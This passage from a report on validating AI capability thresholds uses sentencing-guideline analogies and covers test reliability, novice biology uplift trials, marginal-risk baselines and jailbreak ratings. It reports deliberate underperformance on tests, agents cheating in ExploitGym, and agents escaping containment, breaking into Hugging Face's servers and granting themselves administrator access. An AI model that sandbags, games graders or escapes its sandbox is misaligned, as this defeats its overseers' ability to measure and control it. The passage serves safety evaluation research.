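AI tests can fail in the same way, as the virology test did once every frontier model outscored the experts. The Commission has since proposed removing the distinction between pure methamphetamine and mixtures.

### Sentences that follow the guideline

The Commission can't simply check its levels against newer sentences, because the guidelines influence those sentences. Suppose a guideline recommends 63 to 78 months for an offence, and judges would otherwise give 40. If they all follow the guideline, the new average will fall within the recommended range. An analyst who takes that average as evidence of what judges think will wrongly conclude that they agree with the guideline.

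Advisory guidelines weaken this effect but don't remove it, because *Gall* still requires judges to begin by calculating the guideline range and to use it as their first benchmark. Suppose the range centres on 70 months, and judges who would otherwise give 40 months move 80% of the way towards 70. Their average sentence will be 64 months (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40). If the Commission repeatedly resets the guideline to the latest average, it will fall to 64 months, then about 59, then about 55. Those three revisions close only about half of the gap between the original guideline and the judges' own view, and the guideline would never move if judges followed it completely.

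Departures from the guidelines are more informative, but they have other causes too. In return for help with other cases, prosecutors asked for lower sentences for 20.8% of crack defendants in 1992 and 32.6% in 1994. They may have thought the guideline too harsh, or they may have needed more witnesses. Average drug sentences fell by about 20% in the later 1990s, and some observers concluded that judges and lawyers were working around the guidelines. The U.S. Sentencing Commission also found signs that the crimes had become less serious.

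The Commission's 1991 evaluation of the guidelines was circular in a related way. It compared sentences from before and after the guidelines, matched cases by factors the guidelines use, such as drug quantity, and concluded that similar offenders now received more similar sentences. Alschuler objects that this showed only that judges followed the guidelines more closely once the guidelines existed. Earlier judges may have sentenced consistently by some other standard, such as how dangerous each offender was. The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reanalysed some of the data and rejected the Commission's conclusion.

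Later studies avoided this by measuring how much a sentence depended on which judge the defendant got. In one study of 41 cities, which Alschuler discusses, the judge's identity explained 2.40% of the variation in sentences before the guidelines and 1.64% afterwards, so disparity fell by that measure. But the typical difference between judges rose from 8.89 to 9.69 months, because sentences had become longer.

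Even a clear fall in sentencing disparity would not have shown that the severity levels were right. The U.S. Sentencing Commission pointed out in 1987 that it could make sentences uniform by sending every offender to prison for two years.

To test a severity level, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from applying the guideline, such as reoffending after release or a defendant's actual role in a drug network. AI developers who restrict every model above a threshold have a similar problem, because the restrictions may be the reason no harm occurred.

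### More outcomes and a moral question

Sentencing produces far more outcomes to study than frontier AI does. Federal courts sentenced 42,107 defendants in the 1993 fiscal year, and the Commission recorded more than 260 facts about each case. Researchers could compare thousands of people who had committed the same offence and follow some of them for years. An AI regulator may have only a few dozen frontier models to compare, and perhaps no confirmed case of the harm it fears. But testers can run the same model thousands of times under different conditions, while a court can't try different sentences on the same person.

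Severity in sentencing is also partly a moral judgement. In a 2002 survey, 73.7% of federal district judges rated drug punishments as harsher than the seriousness of the crimes warranted. The survey is evidence of what judges believe, but no measurement could prove that five years is the right punishment for selling five grams of crack. Whether an AI model can guide a novice through producing a pathogen is a factual question, though nobody has yet found a safe way to settle it. Better tests of the model won't settle how much of that risk a society should accept, because that is a moral question.

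## Testing whether a threshold marks real danger

Researchers could test sentencing levels against evidence that the guidelines hadn't shaped, such as whether people released early from crack sentences reoffended more. Developers can similarly test a capability threshold by checking each step between a test score and expected harm. The early steps are quick to check because a developer can rerun a test within days, but the later ones require trials with people, real incidents or years of waiting. It makes sense to start with the quick checks, because a long trial can't fix a cut score if the same model passes it on one run of the test and falls below it on the next.

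### Repeat runs, more effort and cheating

In the earlier example, a model scored 74 on a 100-question laboratory test with a cut score of 70. Suppose the developer repeats the test with the same questions and gets 74, 69, 72, 76 and 71. The average is 72.4, but one of the five runs would have cleared the model. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which figure counts. If a model averages 68, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, the choice makes a large difference:

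| Score that counts | Chance of flagging the model |
|---|---|
| Average of five runs | 5% |
| A single run | 23% |
| Highest of five runs | 73% |

The highest score suits a developer worried about attackers who have time for many attempts, but the developer must then also run the test five times on each reference model.

Repeating the same questions measures only how much a model's score varies by chance from one run to the next. The developer needs new questions of equal difficulty to measure how much the score depends on which questions were chosen. A sharp drop in the score on the new questions also suggests that the model had seen the old ones in training.

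The developer can check how fully it has elicited a model's abilities by doubling the computing effort several times. Suppose a second model scores 58 with normal effort, then 63, 67 and 68 after successive doublings. The gains are shrinking, so 68 is probably close to the highest score this set-up can produce. If each doubling had added 5 points, the model would have reached 73, and the developer could treat that score only as a minimum. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology tasks that also require software skills, uses the most reasoning effort or output that each provider supports. It can therefore compare models near their limits, though outsiders could still get better results with different tools.

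A model that recognises a test may deliberately score low. Testers can look for this by adding harmless questions that human experts find equally hard. If earlier models did about as well on both kinds, but a new one scores 84 on the harmless questions and 61 on the dangerous ones, it may be holding back. The gap could also arise because the developer trained the model to refuse or removed dangerous material from its training data. Testers can investigate further by training a copy on correct answers to some of the dangerous questions and testing it on the rest. The copy should improve quickly if the model was holding back, but only a little if it lacks the knowledge. Adding more questions may not help. Kaur points out that if a model follows a single strategy throughout a test, the results can't reveal more than that strategy does.

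Cheating makes scores too high instead. In ExploitGym, a model has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that when OpenAI ran it in July 2026, agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. OpenAI's grader checked only whether an agent had the right text, so cheated answers would have counted as successful attacks. The agents went on to break into real systems, which took more skill than the score could measure.

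Testers therefore have to read the records of successful attempts. They should start with tasks that no model had solved before, where a success is either a real advance or a cheat. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks.

### Eighteen versions of one rule

Even when the scores are sound, the cutoff may depend on arbitrary choices. A sensitivity analysis varies those choices one at a time and counts how often the verdict changes.

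The nine reference models in the earlier example scored 38, 44, 47, 52, 55, 58, 61, 64 and 68. The developer took the highest score and subtracted 12 points, which gave a cut score of 56. Suppose the models came out in that order. Another careful developer could have made different choices:

- It could have used only models at least six months old, which leaves out 68, or at least a year old, which leaves out 64 as well.
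- It could have started from the second-highest score.
- It could have subtracted 8 or 16 points.

Combining three time windows, two statistics and three margins gives 18 versions of the rule, including the developer's own. Their cut scores range from 42 to 60.

| New model's score | Verdict under the developer's rule | Alternatives that reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Passes | 3 of 17 |
| 50 | Passes | 9 of 17 |
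| 54 | Passes | 14 of 17 |
| 58 | Flagged | 1 of 17 |
| 62 | Flagged | 0 of 17 |

The developer's cut score is 56, so a model that scores 54 passes, but 14 of the 17 alternatives would flag it. Only one alternative has a higher cut score, which makes the developer's rule among the most lenient. Someone who sees only the developer's cut score would not know either fact.

The developer should list the alternatives before it knows the new model's score. Otherwise it could add a dozen versions that barely differ from its own and report a low flip rate. Verdicts can be unstable in practice. When Anthropic measured its own progress, the choice of breakpoint alone could put the result above or below its twofold threshold.

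A low flip rate shows only that the choices hardly affect the result. All 18 versions use the same nine models, so they could all give the same wrong result for a new model.

### Replaying a fixed rule on past models

A developer can test whether a rule separates dangerous models from harmless ones by applying it to earlier models that people now know more about. Investors test trading rules on old prices in much the same way. The test has four steps.

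1. The developer writes down the whole rule, including the test version, the elicitation effort, the margin and how to choose reference models.
2. It goes through past models in order of release and applies the rule to each, using only information that was available on that date.
3. It records every verdict before it looks at later evidence.
4. It compares the verdicts with evidence from other sources, such as uplift trials, exercises led by experts and real incidents.

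A threshold rule should be compared with simply flagging the newest models, because models improve over time and the dangerous ones are probably among the newest. Suppose later evidence shows that 4 of 16 past models had the dangerous capability, and that the rule flagged 7 models, including all 4. Picking 7 models at random would catch all 4 only about 2% of the time. But if the four are the newest, flagging the latest seven models would also catch them all, without any test. A useful test has to do better than that, for example by clearing a recent model that later proves harmless.

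Developers can also overlook misses in a replay if they investigate only the models they flagged. In the first section's example, the test flagged 12 of 40 models, including three of the four dangerous ones. Someone who investigated only those 12 would find the three and conclude that the test had caught every dangerous model. Investigating seven of the 28 unflagged models, chosen at random, would give a one-in-four chance of finding the fourth.

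People who write a rule usually know how past models turned out and can adjust the rule to fit those results. The first fair test of the rule is therefore on models released after the rule is final.

A replay also needs some models that the rule doesn't flag. The expert threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test flags every model in the earlier comparison, so a replay can't show whether that threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

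Kaur gives a way to measure how well a test separates dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose testers try to get dangerous help from a model, and their method works on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. If the method works on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, even five independent failures cut the odds less than that. If it works equally often on both, a failure is no evidence. Reports of attack success give only the first percentage, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

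Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest using earlier trials to predict how much a new model will help people. They would fit a statistical model that estimates uplift from several benchmark scores, and run trials with people only as spot checks and on new models whose predicted uplift exceeds a limit. Accurate predictions for AI models left out of the fit would be good evidence that the scores track uplift. But their list of published evaluations contains only nine uplift ratios, from four kinds of task, which is far too few to tell which benchmarks predict uplift.

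### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A direct check is to see what people can do in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and 81% were undergraduates. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

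The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Participants received goals but no instructions for five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

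The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The models seemed more helpful with individual steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance, but was significant among the 128 people who had attended at least 35 sessions. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

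Hong and colleagues then combined the five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. It gave an estimated 1.42-fold uplift for a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% chance that AI models help at all. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend that wasn't statistically significant.

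The participants' records suggest why the effect was small. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better for showing how to handle cells. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture to them. In the cell-growing task, people who used the models more didn't do significantly better.

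The effect is much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. A cut score on written questions can therefore mark real uplift in written work without showing much about what a novice can do at a laboratory bench.

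That gap may narrow as machines do more of the manual work. In a test described in *ABC-Bench*, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for joining pieces of DNA, and a laboratory robot carried them out successfully. The novice trial measured a limit set by people's manual skill, which matters less to someone with access to such a robot.

### What the trial means for the precautions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards, and in June OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for biology. The trial began at the end of June. Its main result does not show whether these precautions were needed, even though it might suggest that both companies overreacted.

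Both companies acted on the possibility of danger and did not claim to have proof. The trial could refute their concern only by ruling out a dangerous amount of help, and its intervals still include a doubling. The upper limit of 2.62 is just below the ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable in its own planning trial, but Anthropic scored written plans, while Hong and colleagues counted successful laboratory work.

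The trial also left out important parts of the threat. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which made the work easier than an attacker's would be. But they limited participants to eight weeks and kept the tasks separate, while an attacker could practise for longer and use a model more skilfully. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

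The trial also does not confirm that the precautions were necessary, since it found no clear increase in complete successes. A member of the trial team writes in METR (2026) that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Lowering them somewhat seems right given this evidence.

The trial also couldn't show whether crossing a particular threshold made a difference. Participants could switch freely between several leading models, and no group used only a weaker one, so the researchers could measure only whether leading models helped. Testing a threshold requires one group with a flagged model and another with an unflagged one. According to METR's post, adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited its participants.

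### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For two groups of equal size, the approximate number of people needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the success rates without and with the model. The figure 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from choosing 80% power. To detect a rise from 6% to 12%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.162 ÷ 0.0036, or about 350 people per group. With 76 per group, the power is only about 25%.

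| Success rate with the model, if it is 6% without | People per group for 80% power | Power with 76 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1,205 | 10% |
| 12% | 353 | 25% |
| 18% | 111 | 64% |
| 30% | 36 | 98% |

A trial of this size would miss a true doubling about three times in four but would almost certainly detect a fivefold increase. Hong and colleagues calculate a power of about 36% for doubled odds of success. Their figure is higher than the roughly 25% here, probably because their main test looked only for an improvement, which takes fewer people than looking for a change in either direction.

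The researchers expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expert advice and a pilot study had suggested. A missing base rate caused this problem too, because nobody knew how often novices succeed without AI. The trial has now provided a first estimate, which should help the next team choose a better sample size.

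Before choosing a sample size, a research team has to decide the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power to detect that effect, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They give a fivefold uplift as an example. With a 6% success rate in the control group, detecting an uplift that large takes about 60 people per group, so the novice trial was large enough to detect it. Detecting a doubling with the same power would take about 585 people per group.

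A trial is cheaper if it only needs to detect large effects, so a developer has a reason to claim that only large effects matter. The developer should justify its choice of effect size by estimating harm before it works out the budget.

The novice trial cost $1.9 million. If costs rose in proportion to participants, a trial with 353 people per group would cost about $8.8 million, though METR's post says most costs are fixed. It describes the shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle, since a team of four worked on the trial for over a year. Developers also released four frontier models while the trial was running. The post therefore proposes large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, which developers can still run for every release. This would work only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards later, which isn't possible once anyone can download the weights.

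### Ruling out an effect that matters

A trial with ten people would rarely find a significant difference even if the model helped a great deal, yet people often take the lack of one to mean that the model doesn't help. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter.

The researchers first set a limit, such as a change of 10 percentage points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject an increase of 10 points or more and one to reject a decrease that large. If they reject both, they conclude that any effect is smaller than the limit. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between -10 and +10 points. For a safety threshold only the increase matters, so they only need to check that the upper end of the interval is below +10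 points.

In the novice trial, the rate of complete success was 1.4 percentage points lower in the group with models than in the group without. By a standard method for small counts, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +5.4 points. The trial rules out an increase of 10 points, but not one of 4 points. It narrowly rules out an increase of 6 points, but wouldn't have if one more person in the group with models had succeeded.

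The trial can rule out a 6-percentage-point increase and still allow a doubling, because the true success rate without models may be lower than 6.6%. If it is 4%, a doubling adds only 4 points. The researchers therefore have to choose both the limit and whether to express it in points or as a ratio before they see the results.

Equivalence tests also need large samples. If a model has no effect and the success rate is 6% in both groups, a trial needs about 190 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 6-point increase.

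This matters most for developers who want to show that a model adds no danger beyond that of existing models. Reflection ran a small trial comparing its Beam model with Kimi K3, another company's model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from one of the two models. In a trial this small, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the new model adds no risk. An equivalence test would show how large an increase in risk is still consistent with the data.

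### The break-in at Hugging Face as evidence

Real incidents can also test a threshold, as long as investigators know how the developer had classified the models beforehand. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful case because OpenAI and outside investigators have published a lot about it.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents escaped their isolated test environment, found passwords and access keys on the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers. An internal research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data to a public page.

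OpenAI can't have placed either model at the Critical level before the break-in, because it first used that level in September. Even if it had classified the internal model as High, its framework wouldn't have required stronger safeguards during the test, because OpenAI never intended to release that model.

Several things went wrong at once, and only some of them are evidence about capability, so they don't necessarily show that the Critical threshold was too high.

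| What happened | What it is mainly evidence of |
|---|---|
| Agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in real software | Capability |
| Agents used keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet | Weak security outside OpenAI |
| A package server that the agents could use had its own access to the internet | Poor containment |
| Staff had noticed agents exchanging messages in May, but the incident team's leaders didn't grasp what this meant | Poor monitoring |
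| Agents kept looking for ways to cheat on tasks that seemed impossible | The model's behaviour, as distinct from its ability |

OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI claims that the protections it uses for released models would have detected the activity. If so, customers were less exposed than the break-in suggests, but that doesn't change how capable the internal model was.

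Investigators could test whether poor containment or the model's capability explains the escape by running the test again, with weaker and stronger models, in a sealed copy of the original environment. If much weaker models also get out, the main problem was containment, but if only the strongest do, capability made the difference. Investigators could also put the internal model in a repaired environment to see whether it still escapes. METR wants independent investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were on and whether training had encouraged the behaviour. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

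Agents from separate tests shared their findings and built on each other's work, which OpenAI believes made them far more capable than any single agent. A cut score based on one agent working alone would understate what such a group can do. In another test, a model from the same family as Astra gave itself administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left behind, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Someone who saw only that last step would instead overestimate what the model had done by itself.

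The break-in is good evidence that a model below Critical could find and exploit unknown flaws in real systems without a person directing it. That is a strong reason to require safeguards during development at a level lower than Critical. The break-in is weaker evidence about where the Critical threshold should be, because that level describes attacks on many well-protected systems, and the agents relied partly on exposed keys. When OpenAI first disclosed its involvement, it promised to review the case under its Preparedness Framework.

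A single incident also has no comparison group. We don't know how many other models would have escaped under the same conditions, or how many have escaped from tests without anyone noticing. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm that led to the discovery until 19 July, six days after the agents' attack on Hugging Face ended. The absence of known incidents with another model is therefore weak evidence that its classification is right, for the same reason that twenty releases without a catastrophe are weak evidence.

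### Forecasts registered in advance

After a trial or an incident, people can easily claim that the threshold predicted the outcome. A developer can prevent this by publishing its forecasts beforehand and scoring them when the results are known.

The novice trial had such forecasts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. They asked what share of each group would complete the three core tasks. The table gives the median answers, and the last column divides the second figure by the first:

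| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI models | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately, and the virologists least accurately. But the virologists came closest on uplift, because they expected novices to do well with or without AI. The ranking depends on which quantity is scored, so whoever registers the forecasts has to choose it in advance. With only 17 virologists and one trial, either ranking could also be luck.

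Forecasters often grade predictions of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.64, and someone who gives it a 30% chance scores 0.09. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

To test a threshold, the developer needs forecasts for both flagged and unflagged models. Suppose it predicts that 12% of novices will complete the core tasks with a flagged model and 7% with an unflagged one. If a large trial finds 7% for both, crossing the threshold made no difference to the novices. The developer can also give the threshold verdicts to one group of forecasters but not to another. If the first group's predictions score no better over many questions, the verdicts add nothing to what the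 forecasters already knew.

The forecasts should concern events that will settle the question soon. Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3% before the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. Nobody can score such a forecast soon enough to be useful, because an event with a 0.3% yearly chance happens about once in 330 years.

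Forecasts of rare disasters can help a developer choose the smallest effect that matters. Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a repeat trial in which 5% succeed without AI and 25% succeed with it. The median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If each outbreak killed 100,000 people, that increase would mean 400 more expected deaths in a year. The estimate is only a collective guess, and the outbreaks include laboratory accidents, but it gives a developer a starting point for deciding whether a fivefold uplift is already too much.

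A repeat of the trial would be a better subject for scored forecasts. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI models to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of them gave answers between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, a narrow range given that the forecasters had just overestimated the first result by a factor of five. Distinguishing 7% from 11% would also be hard without a trial several times larger than the first.

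### Results that would discredit a threshold

A developer should write down what would count against its threshold before it runs any of these tests.

| Test | Data needed | Result that would discredit the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Is the score sound? | Repeat runs, new questions, higher effort, equally hard harmless questions and records of successful attempts | The verdict changes between runs, the score keeps rising with effort, or cheating or deliberate underperformance explains it |
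| Is the cut score stable? | Scores of the reference models and a list of alternative rules, fixed in advance | Many reasonable alternatives reverse the verdict on models that matter |
| Does it separate models? | A replay of the fixed rule, with later evidence on flagged models and a sample of unflagged ones | The rule flags harmless models as often as dangerous ones, or does no better than release dates |
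| Does crossing it go with uplift? | A randomised trial with flagged and unflagged models, large enough to detect the smallest effect that matters | The trial rules out an important difference between the two, or people get dangerous help from an unflagged model |
| Do incidents fit? | Each model's earlier classification, the safeguards in use and reruns under controlled conditions | Unflagged models cause the harm in question, and reruns show that their capability made it possible |
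| Do forecasts come true? | Dated forecasts made with and without the threshold verdicts, and the outcomes | Forecasters who know the verdicts score no better than those who don't |

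## Revising a threshold after models pass it

When a new model passes a capability threshold, or every model scores near the top of a test, the developer can apply the safeguards, replace the test or move the threshold. Moving the threshold is tempting because it removes the warning with almost no effort. Each response needs different evidence.

### Safeguards first

A developer needs no new evidence to apply the safeguards, because it chose the threshold in advance for this purpose. Applying them is also the sensible response when a test can no longer rule out danger. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a written case about the risk that a model would pursue its own goals if the model could automate all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below this threshold but had doubts, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway in February 2026,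 as it had promised when it released Opus 4.5.

Replacing a test requires evidence of a problem with it, such as scores close to the maximum, leaked questions or cheating. The new cut score should represent the same level of ability as the old one. Suppose the old cut score is 70 and new models all score above 90. The developer writes a harder test and gives it to two older models. The one that scored 64 on the old test scores 24 on the new one, and the one that scored 76 scores 36. A straight line between these points converts the old cut score of 70 to 30. If the developer chose 45 instead, it would raise the threshold by the equivalent of 15 points on the old test while appearing only to change the questions. A real conversion needs more than two models, and it works only if both tests measure the same ability.

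Changing a threshold requires evidence about danger. A developer could justify raising it with a trial that rules out an important effect for models above the old threshold, or with a lasting improvement in defences. It should lower the threshold if people get dangerous help from a model that the test cleared. A long period without harm is poor evidence for a higher threshold if every flagged model had safeguards, because the safeguards may have prevented the harm.

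*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes standard risk management as a process in which an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses the risk. A developer that chooses a new threshold after seeing a model's score reverses that order. It can reduce the problem by keeping the safeguards on that model and applying the new threshold only to later models.

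### Ten releases that each add 10%

A developer may also want to relax a requirement because people can already get the same capability elsewhere. This argument rests on marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes safety frameworks as most useful when a model offers more than an equally effective alternative to existing tools. For example, if criminals can already download a free model that writes a certain kind of malicious code, blocking another model from writing it inconveniences honest users and stops few attacks.

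*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, calls the approach sensible in general and notes that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk. The baseline can be human performance, the world at some past date, the company's own previous model or a competitor's current one.

Alaga and Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers do not consistently say which they use. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons refers to a world with only the best models of 2023. Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, counts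 help beyond "other publicly available research or tools". Its baseline therefore rises whenever somebody releases a better tool.

Alaga and Chen object to post-AI baselines, which compare a new model's risk with the risk from models already available, because every model can look like a small step while the total danger grows. Suppose a developer accepts any release that adds no more than 15% to the existing risk, and each of ten releases adds 10%. The developer would accept all ten, and the risk would rise to about 2.6 times its original level.

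| Release | Total risk compared with the start | 15% limit against the previous release | 15% limit against the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 times | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 1.21 times | Passes | Fails |
| 5 | 1.61 times | Passes | Fails |
| 8 | 2.14 times | Passes | Fails |
| 10 | 2.59 times | Passes | Fails |

Each release stays well below the marginal limit, yet total risk reaches about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1<sup>10</sup>). If each release added the full 15%, the total would quadruple. A developer could also avoid the limit for a model that adds 21% by releasing it in two steps of 10%. The rolling baseline for AI progress hides acceleration in the same way.

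A stricter marginal limit wouldn't solve this. Each of ten releases could add only about 1.4% if the total increase were to stay within 15%. Nobody can measure a change that small, since the trial with 153 novices would probably have missed a doubling. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline avoids the problem because the effects of successive releases add up until they are large enough to detect.

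### When one company's risk replaces another's

The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* makes a moral objection. It describes a hypothetical laboratory whose careless work on viruses has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. If a second laboratory were equally careless, that would not make the first one's conduct acceptable.

The analogy is sound for accidents, because the risks from the two laboratories add up. Each laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 21%. AI agents escaping from a company's tests, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, are a risk of this kind, and a competitor's poor containment doesn't reduce it.

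Deliberate misuse can be different, because an attacker who can't use one model may use another. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and each model faces 100 misuse attempts a year. The first company's safeguards stop 90% of attempts and the second's stop 70%. The first company then relaxes its safeguards so that they stop 75%.

| How attackers behave | Successful attempts before | Successful attempts after |
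|---|---|---|
| They stay with the model they started with | 40 | 55 |
| They all move to the model with weaker safeguards | 60 | 60 |

Relaxing the safeguards adds 15 successful attempts if the attackers stay and none if they all move. The argument from marginal risk therefore depends on how easily attackers switch, and a company that relies on it should have evidence about that.

If the second company later improves its safeguards to stop 95% of attempts, the first company's safeguards become the weaker ones. If every attacker then uses the first company's model, 50 of the 200 attempts succeed, compared with 20 if that company had kept its original safeguards. A rule that lets a company relax its safeguards should therefore also specify when it must restore them.

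A developer can reasonably use both kinds of baseline for different decisions. Comparing its model with the best one already available helps it judge whether withholding the model would prevent much harm. A comparison with a fixed date shows whether the danger from AI as a whole has grown too large. A developer that publishes only the first comparison does not answer that question.

### Clauses about competitors

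OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk".

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets conditions on the clause. The company promises to first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, and to publicly acknowledge any adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In the example above, the condition about overall risk would forbid the adjustment if attackers stay and allow it if they move. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in, so the clause may change.

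Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which separated what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. The first version had promised a pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

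Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen.

Version 3.4 promises a delay in two situations, both involving models past the threshold for automated research:

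- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

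The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the most likely situation, in which a competitor is close behind and has weaker safeguards, is missing. Anthropic can then continue, but if it relies on marginal risk, its risk report must compare its models with competitors' and explain the benefits of going ahead. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total.

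### A jailbreak rating with a moving zero

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft system for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
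| Scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide it throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs large spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

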